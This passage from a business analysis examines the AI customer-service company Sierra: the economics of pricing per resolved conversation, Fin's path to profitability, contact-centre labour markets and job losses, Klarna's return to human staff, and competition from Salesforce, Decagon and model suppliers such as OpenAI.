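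Small companies can buy at these list prices, but large ones negotiate. Aissist (2026), which sells a competing agent, cites contracts with Sierra's rival Decagon that range from $105,000 to about $923,000 a year, with a median of $432,750. The figures come from Vendr, which tracks software purchases, but Vendr doesn't disclose how many contracts it saw.

### What a resolution costs the supplier

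The supplier runs its models in every conversation but earns money only from the successful ones. Its gross margin on each outcome is therefore:

1 − c / (p × r)

Here c is the average cost of a conversation, p is the price of an outcome, and r is the resolution rate, the share of conversations that count as resolutions. The product p × r is the average income per conversation, including conversations that earn nothing. The cost includes inference (the computing needed each time a model responds), any human review, phone charges and other direct expenses.

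*Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with a cost of $0.10 per conversation and Fin's price of $0.99. The 40% and 25% rows below are from the paper, and the other two use the same formula. Each row is for 10,000 conversations.

| Resolution rate | Income | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
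| 65% | $6,435 | $1,000 | $5,435 | 84.5% |
| 40% | $3,960 | $1,000 | $2,960 | 74.7% |
| 25% | $2,475 | $1,000 | $1,475 | 59.6% |
| 10% | $990 | $1,000 | −$10 | −1.0% |

When the resolution rate falls from 40% to 25%, the margin drops by only 15 percentage points, but gross profit halves. A supplier that reports only its margin can therefore make a serious fall in performance look mild. Suppliers care so much about small improvements because, in the table's example, each extra point in the resolution rate brings in $99 at no extra cost.

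In practice, c tends to rise with r, because the easiest requests are usually the first that an agent learns to resolve, and harder ones need longer conversations, more capable models and more checking. Failed conversations can also be the most expensive, since an agent may try several approaches before it gives up. If the shop changes its return policy without telling Sierra, the agent may fail for weeks, and Sierra pays for the computing while earning nothing.

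### How Fin turned a loss into a profit

Fin is the best-documented real case. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, explained its pricing in an October 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*. Before the 2023 launch, McCabe's staff expected each resolution to cost the company $1.21. McCabe set the price at $0.99 anyway, because it was simple and attractive, and accepted a loss of 22 cents per resolution. The product later became profitable and reached "software-level gross margins". McCabe had given a similar account in May 2025, when TBPN Digest's *Eoghan McCabe on Intercom's AI agent Fin* (2025) recorded a launch cost of around $1.20 and margins that were by then "very, very healthy".

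Fergal Reid, who runs Fin's AI group, said in the October interview that the resolution rate had risen from about 35% at launch to about 65%. Reid estimated that better language models accounted for only a couple of percentage points of the increase. The rest came from Fin's own work on finding and ranking the right help articles and writing instructions for the models, which added about one point a month.

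Rike and Buchanan attribute most of the improvement in Fin's margin to this higher resolution rate, but the numbers don't support that. If a resolution cost $1.21 when Fin resolved 35% of conversations, a conversation cost about 42 cents. At that cost, a 65% rate would lower the cost of a resolution to 65 cents and raise the margin from −22% to 34%, still well short of the roughly 80% typical of software.

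To reach an 80% margin, Fin would also have had to cut the cost of a conversation to about 13 cents. That cut alone, with the resolution rate still at 35%, would have raised the margin to 63%. So if "software-level" means close to 80%, the lower cost per conversation raised the margin more than the higher resolution rate did. This is only an estimate, because the $1.21 was a forecast and McCabe didn't say which resolution rate it assumed. Fin has also never published its current cost or margin.

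Falling model prices were only part of the reason for the saving. Reid said that the price of processing a given amount of text had dropped a lot, but that Fin processed much more text than at launch because it was answering harder questions. Fin also replaced some of the models it rented. According to Chain of Thought, a podcast on which Reid appeared, the company had been spending $250,000 a month on OpenAI's models to summarise customers' questions, and saved almost all of that by switching to a small open-weight model that it had adapted itself.

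Fin could keep its price at $0.99 while its costs fell because human support was much more expensive. McCabe said that a resolution by the company's own employees cost $26, including salaries, benefits and offices. Other companies had told McCabe that theirs cost as little as $5, which was still five times Fin's price, so clients had little reason to demand a lower one. Fin's research also found, according to TBPN Digest, that only 65% of the tickets employees marked as resolved actually were.

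### Sierra's missing margin

Sierra doesn't disclose its gross margin, so outsiders can't tell whether it resembles Fin's in 2023 or the one Fin now reports. Taylor says Sierra earns software margins but gives no number. The nearest evidence is an industry survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, cited by Rike and Buchanan, which found an average gross margin on AI products of 45% in 2025. Companies expected 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. For ordinary subscription software, Rike and Buchanan cite a median of 80% from the benchmarking firm Benchmarkit.

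At an 80% gross margin, Sierra's $400 million of ARR would produce $320 million of gross profit a year, and the $30 billion valuation would be 94 times gross profit. At 53%, gross profit would be $212 million and the multiple would be 142. A buyer who assumes Sierra has the margins of an ordinary software company could therefore be paying about 50% more for each dollar of gross profit than they think.

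Suppose Sierra resolves 60% of conversations and charges $1.50 for each one it resolves. It then earns an average of 90 cents per conversation. To keep 80% of that, it can spend no more than 18 cents, and to keep 53%, no more than 42 cents. A short text chat could easily cost less than 18 cents, but a 10-minute phone call might cost more if it involves 10 to 15 model calls per turn, backup requests to other suppliers and several supervisors.

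If Sierra counts its agent builders' pay as a cost of delivering the service, its gross margin will be lower than if it counts that pay as a sales or product development expense. Companies have some freedom in how they classify these salaries, so a buyer who gets to see Sierra's margin should ask where they appear.

### Whether outcome prices can hold

Sierra expects its prices to hold even as computing gets cheaper. In its 2026 post, Sierra argues that suppliers who charge for usage will have to lower their prices as models get cheaper. But an outcome is worth the same to the client whatever the model costs. An insurer gains as much from a processed claim when the computing costs one cent as when it costs a dollar. If Sierra is right, it will keep the savings as profit.

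Fin's history partly supports this. Its price per resolution is still $0.99 more than three years after launch, although the cost of delivering one has fallen well below that. McCabe expects to charge more, perhaps $1.99 to $4.99, for resolutions that save an employee an hour or more of work.

But an outcome's value to a client only limits how much the client will pay. If two suppliers can process the same claim equally well, the client can choose the cheaper one, and the price will move towards the suppliers' costs. HubSpot's price cut shows that this has started for simple questions. In the example with a cost of $0.10 and a 40% resolution rate, a supplier that had to match HubSpot's $0.50 would see its gross profit on 10,000 conversations fall from $2,960 to $1,000.

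More valuable outcomes may also face price pressure. Fin charges $9.99 when its agent finds that a potential buyer meets a client's criteria and sends them on to book a sales call, start a trial or sign up. HubSpot counts the same kind of check as an ordinary resolution and charges $0.50, even if the person turns out to be unsuitable. The two services may differ in quality, but a twentyfold price gap will be hard to justify once clients compare them. Sierra's best protection is to sell outcomes that few others can deliver reliably, such as completing an insurance claim that takes several calls and passes through old computer systems.

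The research firm Gartner (2026) expects costs to rise instead, predicting that a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore employees cost. Its reasons are that data centres are becoming more expensive, AI suppliers will stop subsidising their prices and start seeking profits, and companies will use AI for harder requests that need more computing and skilled staff. The public summary does not show how Gartner arrived at the $3 figure.

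Gartner and Sierra could both be partly right, because the price of a given amount of computing can fall while the amount used for each resolution rises. Both changes have already happened at Fin, but its overall cost per resolution still fell. Competing suppliers were also still cutting prices in 2026, so a rise to $3 would require a sharp reversal. Such a rise is more plausible for long, complicated phone calls than for questions about orders.

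A higher price wouldn't necessarily hurt Sierra. Gartner's $3 forecast is for what companies will spend, and it is twice Sacra's estimate of what Sierra charges now. Sierra would be hurt if its own costs rose while multi-year contracts fixed its price per outcome. At $1.50 per resolution and a 60% resolution rate, it would lose money once a conversation cost more than 90 cents. If a client paid by usage instead, the client would have to absorb the increase.

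Call Centre Helper's *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback* reports the objection that usage-based contracts contribute to rising costs because the supplier has little reason to control costs. Outcome pricing would remove that cause, but it wouldn't help with another Gartner prediction, that new rules on the right to talk to a human will increase employees' work by 30% by 2028. Sierra would earn no fee from customers who immediately ask for a person.

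### The case for paying per conversation

Decagon, one of Sierra's closest competitors, lets clients pay a fixed rate for every conversation or a higher rate for each resolution. Decagon says the "vast majority" choose to pay per conversation because they don't want to argue about what a resolution is, particularly when an upset customer leaves and the supplier counts that as a success. A client can also predict the bill from the number of conversations it expects, without guessing how many the agent will resolve.

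Ada (2026), another competitor, objects that clients charged per resolution pay more as the agent improves. It compares prices of $1.50 per resolution and $0.35 per conversation for an agent whose resolution rate rises from 25% to 75% over three years. For 10,000 conversations, the per-resolution bill rises from $3,750 to $11,250, while the per-conversation bill stays at $3,500. Clients may also be paying extra for improvements that came partly from their own work, such as writing better help articles.

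Ada's arithmetic is correct but omits the client's savings. The agent resolves 5,000 more conversations, and if each would have cost $10 to handle by phone, the client saves $50,000 for an extra $7,500. Paying per conversation would save the client even more, but only if the agent improved as much under that contract. McCabe argues that it might not, because a supplier paid the same for failed and successful conversations has less reason to work on the failures. The supplier can still lose the client to a better competitor, but that takes longer than losing a fee.

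The choice also depends heavily on the two prices. Paying by resolution is cheaper whenever the resolution rate is below the price per conversation divided by the price per resolution. With Ada's prices, that threshold is $0.35/$1.50, or about 23%, so paying per conversation is cheaper for almost any competent agent. At $1.00 per conversation, the threshold would be 67%, and paying by resolution would be cheaper for many clients.

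McCabe said Fin surveyed its customers and found they didn't want to pay per conversation, which seems to contradict Decagon. Both companies were describing customers who had already chosen them. Decagon's evidence is somewhat better, because its clients made an actual purchase with both options available. But Decagon sets both prices and recommends one of them, so its clients' choices may reflect its offers as much as what they want.

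Surveys suggest outcome pricing is growing but still uncommon. ICONIQ found that 23% of companies building AI products used it in 2026, up from 18% six months earlier. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* puts its use at 18.7%, based on a survey of 830 people who make software decisions at large organisations. *The AI monetization debate shifts again* (Poyar, 2026) reports that Salesforce's deputy finance chief told investors the company's mix of pricing methods was "an anxiety-filled architecture".

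Poyar's newsletter also includes a sponsored summary of an argument by Scott Woody, who runs the billing software company Metronome. Woody thinks outcome pricing is mostly a myth, because only suppliers with enormous market power or very large contracts can measure outcomes well enough to charge for them. He thinks other suppliers should charge for units of work that anyone can count, such as resolved support conversations. Sierra has very large contracts, but by Woody's definition much of what it sells today is countable work, and only the loans, sales and saved subscribers are full outcomes.

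Some clients already pay Sierra per conversation, and it could switch others to this pricing if they asked. Its bills to them would become more predictable, and it would no longer bear the cost of failed conversations. But a conversation is a unit of usage, and Sierra argues that the price of usage will fall with the cost of the underlying models.

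## How much customer service work the agents are taking over

Sierra's valuation may require yearly revenue of $3 billion to $9 billion. At the estimated price of $1.50 per resolution, Sierra would need two billion to six billion resolutions a year to earn that. Companies have far more conversations with their customers than that, so there is enough work in principle. How much of that work companies will hand over is less certain, as is what they will pay when the alternative is often a cheap offshore call centre.

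### What companies spend now

Taylor's estimate of $400 billion a year in worldwide spending is plausible given the number of workers. Bordeaux's profile for Contrary Research (2026) puts the world's contact centre workforce at more than 17 million, so $400 billion would be about $23,500 per worker, including offices, software and managers.

The United States has better figures. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics count of 2,753,000 customer service representatives. The same agency put their median pay at about $42,800 in 2024, which makes their wages roughly $118 billion a year. According to Bordeaux, labour makes up 60% to 80% of a contact centre's costs, so the American total would be between $147 billion and $197 billion. If Taylor is right about the world, the other 14 million workers cost $14,000 to $18,000 each, which is also believable.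 In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion with 1.9 million workers in 2025, or about $21,000 per worker, including profits and better-paid computing work.

About a quarter of the $400 billion goes to outsourcing firms. Contrary Research puts their revenue at $97.3 billion in 2024 and expects it to reach $163.9 billion by 2030. MarketPublishers' *Global Call Center Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2026-2032* gives a similar figure of $101 billion for 2025, but defines the market to include call centres that companies run themselves. $101 billion can't cover both if American wages alone come to $118 billion. Outsourced work is probably the easiest for Sierra to win, because a client can let a contract expire without dismissing anyone.

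If a worker handles 25 conversations a day, 230 days a year, an average conversation costs about $4 worldwide, $9 to $12 in the United States and $2.50 to $3 elsewhere. Sierra's estimated price of $1.50 is about 15% of the American cost, nearly 40% of the world average and at least half the typical cost outside the United States. Taylor's figure of $10 to $20 per call therefore overstates the saving for a company that already uses a call centre in Manila.

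The table shows how much companies would spend on AI agents from all suppliers if the agents took over a tenth or half of today's customer service work, measured by cost.

| Work the agents take | Price compared with a person | Yearly spending on agents | Share Sierra needs for $3 billion | Share Sierra needs for $9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10% | $4 billion | 75% | More than all of it |
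| A tenth | 40% | $16 billion | 19% | 56% |
| Half | 10% | $20 billion | 15% | 45% |
| Half | 40% | $80 billion | 4% | 11% |

Sierra could reach $3 billion in three of the four cases without dominating the market. Reaching $9 billion would require agents to take over far more than a tenth of the work without prices falling. At 10% of the human price, a resolution would cost about 40 cents, only slightly less than HubSpot already charges.

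Gartner has predicted that by 2029 agents will resolve 80% of routine requests on their own and cut operating costs by 30%, as Nicastro (2026) reports in *Sierra Raises $950M at $15B Valuation, Eyes Transformation Beyond Customer Support*. A company would save 30% if agents did half its work at 40% of the cost of human staff, so Gartner's forecast is close to the most favourable row of the table. But agents usually take the short, easy conversations first, so half of a company's conversations may account for much less than half of its costs.

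### What Sierra's clients have reported

Guardian has given the clearest figure for volume. Sierra's agents will handle a million of its dental calls a year, along with payments and questions about claims, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). If one person handles 25 conversations a day, the dental calls are work for about 175 people. At $1.50 per call, they would bring Sierra at most $1.5 million a year. Sierra would need 2,000 contracts of that size to reach $3 billion a year.

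Guardian announced the deal only on 5 November 2026 and gave no targets, so the million calls are still a plan. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge the effect from Guardian's staff numbers, because the technology company HCLTech is taking over the insurer's centre in India and its nearly 2,000 employees under a seven-year deal signed in July.

Sierra itself supplied the results for its other clients. It reported a resolution rate above 70% at the telephone company Singtel, slightly better than Fin's average. Nicastro repeats the figure without defining a resolution or giving the share of Singtel's calls that go to the agent. If half of the calls go to the agent, it resolves about 35% of all calls.

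Sierra reported an 80% cut in the time needed to verify a patient's identity at the health insurer Cigna. If that check used to take one minute of a ten-minute call, the cut would save 48 seconds, or 8% of the call. The figure doesn't show whether the agent went on to solve the patient's problem.

At a healthcare conference in November, Bavor said that a Sierra agent had contacted people who were overdue for a mammogram, offered them appointments at nearby clinics and sent reminders, and that bookings had doubled. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) points out that Bavor didn't name the provider or say how many people had the screening. If, for example, bookings rose from 100 to 200 but attendance fell from 80% to 50%, completed screenings would rise by only 25%, from 80 to 100.

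None of these accounts gives a satisfaction score or describes a comparison group, such as similar patients whom employees called in the same month. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to rule out that a new clinic or an awareness campaign caused part of the increase in bookings.

Sierra's broadest claims are the least useful for measuring how much work its agents do. In February 2026 Sierra wrote that agents built on its platform "touch over 95% of US shoppers". That figure presumably counts everyone who buys from one of its clients, including people who have never spoken to an agent.

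### Call centre jobs since 2023

Employment figures provide a check independent of Sierra and its competitors. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier, and the latest fall is the steepest. If the workforce peaked at about 17 million, about 900,000 call centre jobs have been lost.

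The Philippine industry association reported that contact centres and related office services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Punongbayan considers this a sign that AI has not wiped out the industry.

Both reports can be true because the Philippine gain is only about 7% of the estimated worldwide loss. Some of the work may also have moved there from richer countries, where Revelio Labs found that the decline began. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping offshore call centres grow. If AI lets each offshore worker do more, companies get more for their money and may buy more of the service. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* gives a Philippine total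 of 2 million, but that probably covers the whole outsourcing industry, including computing.

The two counts also differ in method. Revelio Labs builds its data largely from people's online professional profiles, while the Philippine figure comes from an association of employers.

Reports by Revelio Labs and the bank Goldman Sachs don't establish how much AI has affected call centre jobs. Revelio's evidence is more suggestive, because call centre jobs in middle-income countries rose and fell with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, and then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, but better apps and websites could also have reduced calls without affecting other office work. Goldman found slower job growth in industries exposed to AI, notably call centres, in Germany, Australia and the United States, as 이 (2026)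 reports in *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도*. Goldman dates the slowdown from the second half of 2022, so it may have begun before ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year.

The Philippine increase, for its part, doesn't prove that AI is harmless. Punongbayan notes that companies might have hired more people without it.

In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, a drop of 3.7%. WDGC, a consultancy that helps companies choose call centre locations, thinks the true decline is closer to 10%. Even a 10% decline would require few dismissals. WDGC estimates that 30% to 45% of American contact centre workers leave each year, so a company can shrink its workforce quickly by not replacing them.

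More cuts are likely. According to Revelio Labs, the call centre operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other measures, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could lower support costs by 25% to 50%. So far, though, the worldwide fall of about 5% in almost three years is much closer to the table's rows where agents take a tenth of the work than to those where they take half.

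### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has tried replacing customer service staff with AI on a large scale. Its assistant runs on OpenAI's models, so Klarna's experience is evidence about AI agents in general, not about Sierra's product.

In early 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* carried the announcement, in which Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and that solving a problem took under two minutes instead of 11. The 11 minutes can't all have been an employee's working time, because 700 people working 160 hours a month each would have had only about three minutes per conversation.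 The rest was presumably waiting, or time employees spent helping several customers at once.

In August 2024, Klarna said it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected to cut more as AI took over answering customers' questions, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024).

In May 2025, Klarna changed course and began hiring for what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called an "Uber type" customer service workforce. He said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna had also laid off employees who knew the business well. Klarna maintained that customer satisfaction had not dropped. Both accounts could be right, since average satisfaction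 across millions of simple chats can stay high while customers with unusual problems get worse service.

Klarna kept using the assistant. By November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. Klarna's customer service and operations costs still rose 19% from a year earlier, from $42 million to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. Active users rose 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. That is a modest improvement for a company whose assistant had been answering most of its chats for over a year.

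*Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) describes Klarna as having restored customer service hiring. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported 49% fewer employees than three years earlier and 104% more revenue. Computer Weekly attributes the smaller workforce to Klarna not replacing people who left. The headcount covers all employees, so it doesn't show how many customer service workers Klarna has now.

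Klarna's experience is fairly encouraging for Sierra, because a client can decide it replaced too many people and still leave most conversations to AI. But such a client also keeps paying human staff to handle the longest and most expensive conversations.

### AI that helps employees instead

The best study of AI in call centres is about software that assists employees. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. Some workers got it earlier than others, so the economists could compare people with and without it over the same period.

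Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. Less experienced workers benefited most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. A company whose employees all improved by 15% could do the same work in 13% fewer hours. That saving is far smaller than Sierra promises, but the employer avoids the risk of an AI agent acting alone, and outsourcing firms can offer an assistant without Sierra.

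The assistant in the study used a model from the GPT-3 generation, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of today's models. It is still stronger evidence than the figures from Sierra's clients because the study included a comparison. Guardian could get similar evidence about Sierra's agents by sending a random tenth of its dental calls to employees. With 100,000 calls a year in that group, even small differences would be visible.

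### Customers who want a person, and the law

In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service. Most of them probably had older chatbots in mind, and people may feel differently about an agent that answers immediately and completes a return. But if 20% of callers still ask for a person right away, an agent that resolves 75% of the other calls resolves only 60% of all calls.

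Some laws only require companies to disclose their use of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Sierra can easily comply by having the agent say so in its greeting, although some callers will then ask for a person.

Rules that guarantee access to a person matter more. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that stops large companies from relying on automated systems alone and lets customers ask for a human. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Congress has not passed, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer callers to a person in the country if they ask. A company under such rules has to keep enough employees to handle these requests in busy periods, so it saves less than you would expect from its resolution rate.

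The American bill could also help Sierra. It mainly aims to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, and the Federal Communications Commission has made proposals with a similar aim. The Straits Times notes that the prospect of restrictions alone could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines. If companies had to replace a $3 offshore conversation with a $10 American one, an AI agent at $1.50 would save them much more than it does now.

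### Sales, lending and insurance claims

Sierra's investors hope that it won't depend only on call centre budgets. In its February 2026 review, Sierra named three clients whose agents do other work. The agents help people search for homes at Redfin, help originate loans at Rocket Mortgage, and manage subscriptions at SiriusXM. Nicastro adds insurance claims and billing between healthcare providers and insurers.

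A completed loan is worth much more to a client than an answered question. If Sierra earned $200 for its part in each mortgage, a million mortgages would bring in $200 million, the same as about 133 million resolutions at $1.50 each. Agents can also start conversations that companies could not previously afford, such as the mammogram calls. A clinic may never have had enough staff to phone everyone who was overdue. This revenue adds to the $400 billion instead of replacing part of it.

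But there are far fewer loans than phone calls. If customer service brought Sierra $3 billion a year and it wanted another $6 billion from mortgages, at $200 each it would need 30 million mortgages, several times as many as American lenders make in a normal year. Sierra would have to charge much more or succeed in many such markets at once. The income would also be less steady than income from support, and hardly recurring, because people stop refinancing when interest rates rise.

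The agent also does only part of the work. In the United States, a person who takes mortgage applications and negotiates terms for pay generally needs a licence, so employees probably still handle some of what Sierra calls originating a loan. An AI agent can collect photographs and documents for an insurance claim, but a person may have to inspect the damage or decide a disputed case. Charging by outcome becomes harder as people do more of the work.

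Healthcare is a good test of whether Sierra can manage such work. According to Health Data Management, one obstacle is that family doctors and specialists can use different codes for the same kind of appointment, so whoever arranges the visit has to know how both offices work. Having to learn this slows Sierra down, but it protects the company from competitors that can only answer questions.

Companies generally need a person's consent before an AI agent phones them, which limits outbound sales but not incoming calls. The requirement follows from a February 2024 FCC ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. A lender can have agents call existing customers who have agreed to it, but not every homeowner in the country. This favours Sierra's large clients, which already have millions of customers they can ask for consent, over a new lender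 that has none.

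## Competitors, model suppliers and customers' own AI assistants

Even if companies hand billions of conversations a year to AI agents, Sierra has to win a large share of them. Some of its competitors already store clients' customer records or run their phone lines. The companies that supply Sierra's language models have started selling customer service too. Consumers are also getting their own AI assistants, which could deal with a business without speaking to the business's agent.

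### Who else sells customer service agents

Salesforce already holds the customer records that an agent needs, in software that many clients' employees use all day. Salesforce (2026) reported ARR of $1.2 billion for Agentforce, its AI agent business, in the quarter that ended in April 2026, up 205% from a year earlier. That is three times the ARR Sierra reported six months later. But Salesforce also sells AI for sales, marketing and office messaging, as Morgan points out, so only part of that revenue comes from products that compete with Sierra's. If a third of it comes from customer service, that part of Agentforce is about the same size as Sierra.

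Taylor thinks companies like Salesforce are badly placed to sell agents because their salespeople earn money from selling seats, according to TBPN Digest's *Bret Taylor on Sierra's $350M raise, beating incumbent SaaS* (2025). That argument became less convincing when Salesforce and Zendesk began charging per resolution. A support employee who has 25 conversations a day handles about 480 a month. If Salesforce's agent resolved them all at $2 each, Salesforce would earn about $960 a month, more than most seats cost. Salesforce therefore loses from the shift from seats to agents mainly when another company supplies the agent.

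In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. It expected to complete the purchase between November 2026 and January 2027 if regulators approved. Fin has more than 30,000 customers and its own language model for support, Apex. Salesforce says Fin's ready-made agent will suit small and some medium-sized companies that want to start quickly, while Agentforce will serve those that need more customisation. Most of Sierra's clients are much larger than the companies Fin's agent is meant for, so the deal threatens Sierra less than its price suggests. The deal also raises some doubt about Agentforce, since Salesforce would have had less reason to buy another agent if it were fully satisfied with its own.

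Fin and Zendesk sell help desks, the software support employees use to read and answer requests. A company that already uses one can add that supplier's agent without connecting a new system. Sacra's *Sierra becoming brand interface layer* contrasts Fin's bundle of help desk and chatbot with Sierra's single agent for the website, the phone line and everything else. Sierra's clients can keep their help desks, which makes its agent easier to sell to a corporation whose departments use several.

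Other start-ups have no older business to protect. Decagon, the most similar to Sierra, lets clients choose how they pay. Parloa, based in Berlin, specialises in phone calls and has a head start with German-speaking companies. Sierra has more famous clients than either and, after this round, probably far more money. It can afford to send staff to a bank for months before the bank pays much. A smaller company might not survive doing that for ten clients at once.

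Call centres also buy software from companies such as Genesys and NiCE to direct each call to an employee. These suppliers handle every call, including those a client never sends to Sierra, and can offer their own AI agent before a call leaves their system. Unlike Sierra, outsourcing firms such as TP and TaskUs have employees to take the calls an AI agent can't handle. They can sell a client the whole service under one contract, but their employees have less work when AI resolves more calls.

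### What buyers have paid for similar companies

The table compares Sierra's valuation with those of two competitors, Intercom and Decagon, and of Samsara, a listed company that sells software for managing vehicle fleets. The revenue figures for Intercom and Decagon are estimates from Asplund.

| Company | Price | Revenue figure used | Growth over a year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (now Fin), funding round | $1.3 billion (2018) | $90 million revenue at the time | – | 14 |
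| Fin, acquisition | $3.6 billion (June 2026) | $343 million revenue in 2024 | 25% | 10.5 |
| Decagon, using older ARR | $650 million (valuation as of April 2025) | $6 million ARR, end of 2024 | – | 108 |
| Decagon, using newer ARR | $650 million (valuation as of April 2025) | $17 million ARR, April 2025 | 900% | 38 |
| Samsara, stock market value | $15.9 billion (December 2026) | $2.3 billion ARR, December 2026 | – | 7 |
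| Sierra, funding round | $30 billion (November 2026) | $400 million ARR, October 2026 | about 300% | 75 |

Asplund lists a multiple of 108 for Decagon beside its April 2025 ARR of $17 million, but the $650 million valuation is only 38 times that ARR. The 108 matches the $6 million ARR from four months earlier. Neither multiple shows what investors would pay for such a company now, because the figures are too old and Decagon was so small that a few dozen large contracts could have tripled its ARR.

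Fin's revenue figure is also old. If revenue grew another 25% in 2025, it reached about $429 million, and Salesforce agreed to pay 8.4 times that. The commonly quoted multiple of about nine times ARR is between the two results and implies ARR of around $400 million. Sierra's ARR is almost the same, but its valuation is about eight times the price Salesforce agreed to pay for Fin.

That comparison is unfair to Sierra, because much of Fin's revenue comes from its older, slower-growing help desk. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (2026) reports that Fin resolves more than two million requests a week. At the list price of $0.99 per request, the AI agent would bring in about $103 million a year, leaving perhaps $300 million from everything else. If the older business is worth five times its revenue, or $1.5 billion, Salesforce is paying $2.1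 billion for the agent, about 20 times the agent's revenue. That multiple would be about 26 if the older business were valued at three times revenue, and about 15 at seven times.

At 20 times ARR, Sierra would be worth $8 billion. To justify the rest of its $30 billion valuation, it has to grow much faster than Fin's agent, keep larger clients or earn better margins. Salesforce was also buying all of Fin, and buyers normally pay extra for control, which Sierra's investors aren't getting with their stake of about 6%.

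### Suppliers that also compete

Sierra's agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Sierra AI Agent Playbook*, Meta. These suppliers earn money whichever agent company wins a client, but some now also want to serve clients directly.

OpenAI has moved closest to Sierra's business. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some major customers can now pay OpenAI only when its AI completes tasks such as support conversations. OpenAI had been the standard example of a company that charges for usage, and charging for outcomes helped set Sierra apart from it. The offer is for major customers, the same market Sierra sells to. The report doesn't name the customers or explain how OpenAI decides when a task is complete, so it is too early to tell whether this is a serious competing product or a discount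 for a few large accounts.

Anthropic offers a blueprint that companies can adapt to build their own shopping agents. Qikify, which makes software for online shops, lists Priceline, Wix, Square and Intuit among the companies building with it. These companies report larger orders and more visits that end in a sale, rather than fewer calls to employees, so the blueprint threatens Sierra's plans in sales more than its present work.

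Google has supplied AI software to call centres for years, including the software at issue in the *Ambriz* lawsuit. It also worked with Shopify, whose software runs online stores, to develop the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets merchants sell directly in Google Search's AI Mode and the Gemini app (Shopify, 2026). GV, Google's venture capital arm, co-led Sierra's May 2026 round, so Google's parent company gains if Sierra does well, even if Sierra takes clients from Google's call-centre software.

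A model supplier can run its own models at cost, but this may give it only a modest advantage over Sierra. Suppose Sierra earns an average of 90 cents per conversation and spends 18 cents of it on models. If half of those 18 cents is the supplier's profit, the supplier could do the same work for nine cents less and charge about 10% less than Sierra. Under the same assumptions, it could charge about 23% less for a long phone call that uses 42 cents of computing. But the supplier would still need the connections, tests and supervisors that make up much of the work, and staff to set them up.

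According to TBPN Digest, Taylor's answer to the threat is that companies want to buy a solution to their problem, not a model they could use to build one. Anthropic's behaviour supports this. It makes some of the best models in the world, yet SiliconANGLE names it as a customer of Fin. Presumably Anthropic could have built its own support agent but preferred to have its engineers work on something else. That reasoning works best for a company with small support costs. A bank that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on calls has a much stronger reason to build its own agent, or to ask OpenAI to build one.

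A supplier could also hurt Sierra by raising prices or keeping its best model for its own customer service product. Sierra could move work to other models, as it already does when a supplier's service fails. This would protect Sierra as long as several suppliers' models were about equally good. If one supplier's models became much better than the rest, and it also sold customer support and charged by outcome, Sierra would be paying a competitor for the most important part of its product.

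### Taylor's two roles

Taylor runs Sierra and chairs the board of OpenAI, which supplies Sierra and now competes with it. Taylor has to act in OpenAI's interest as a director, which might mean encouraging it to sell customer service agents to large companies. But Taylor is also a founder and shareholder of Sierra, and gains if OpenAI stays out of that business or supplies Sierra cheaply.

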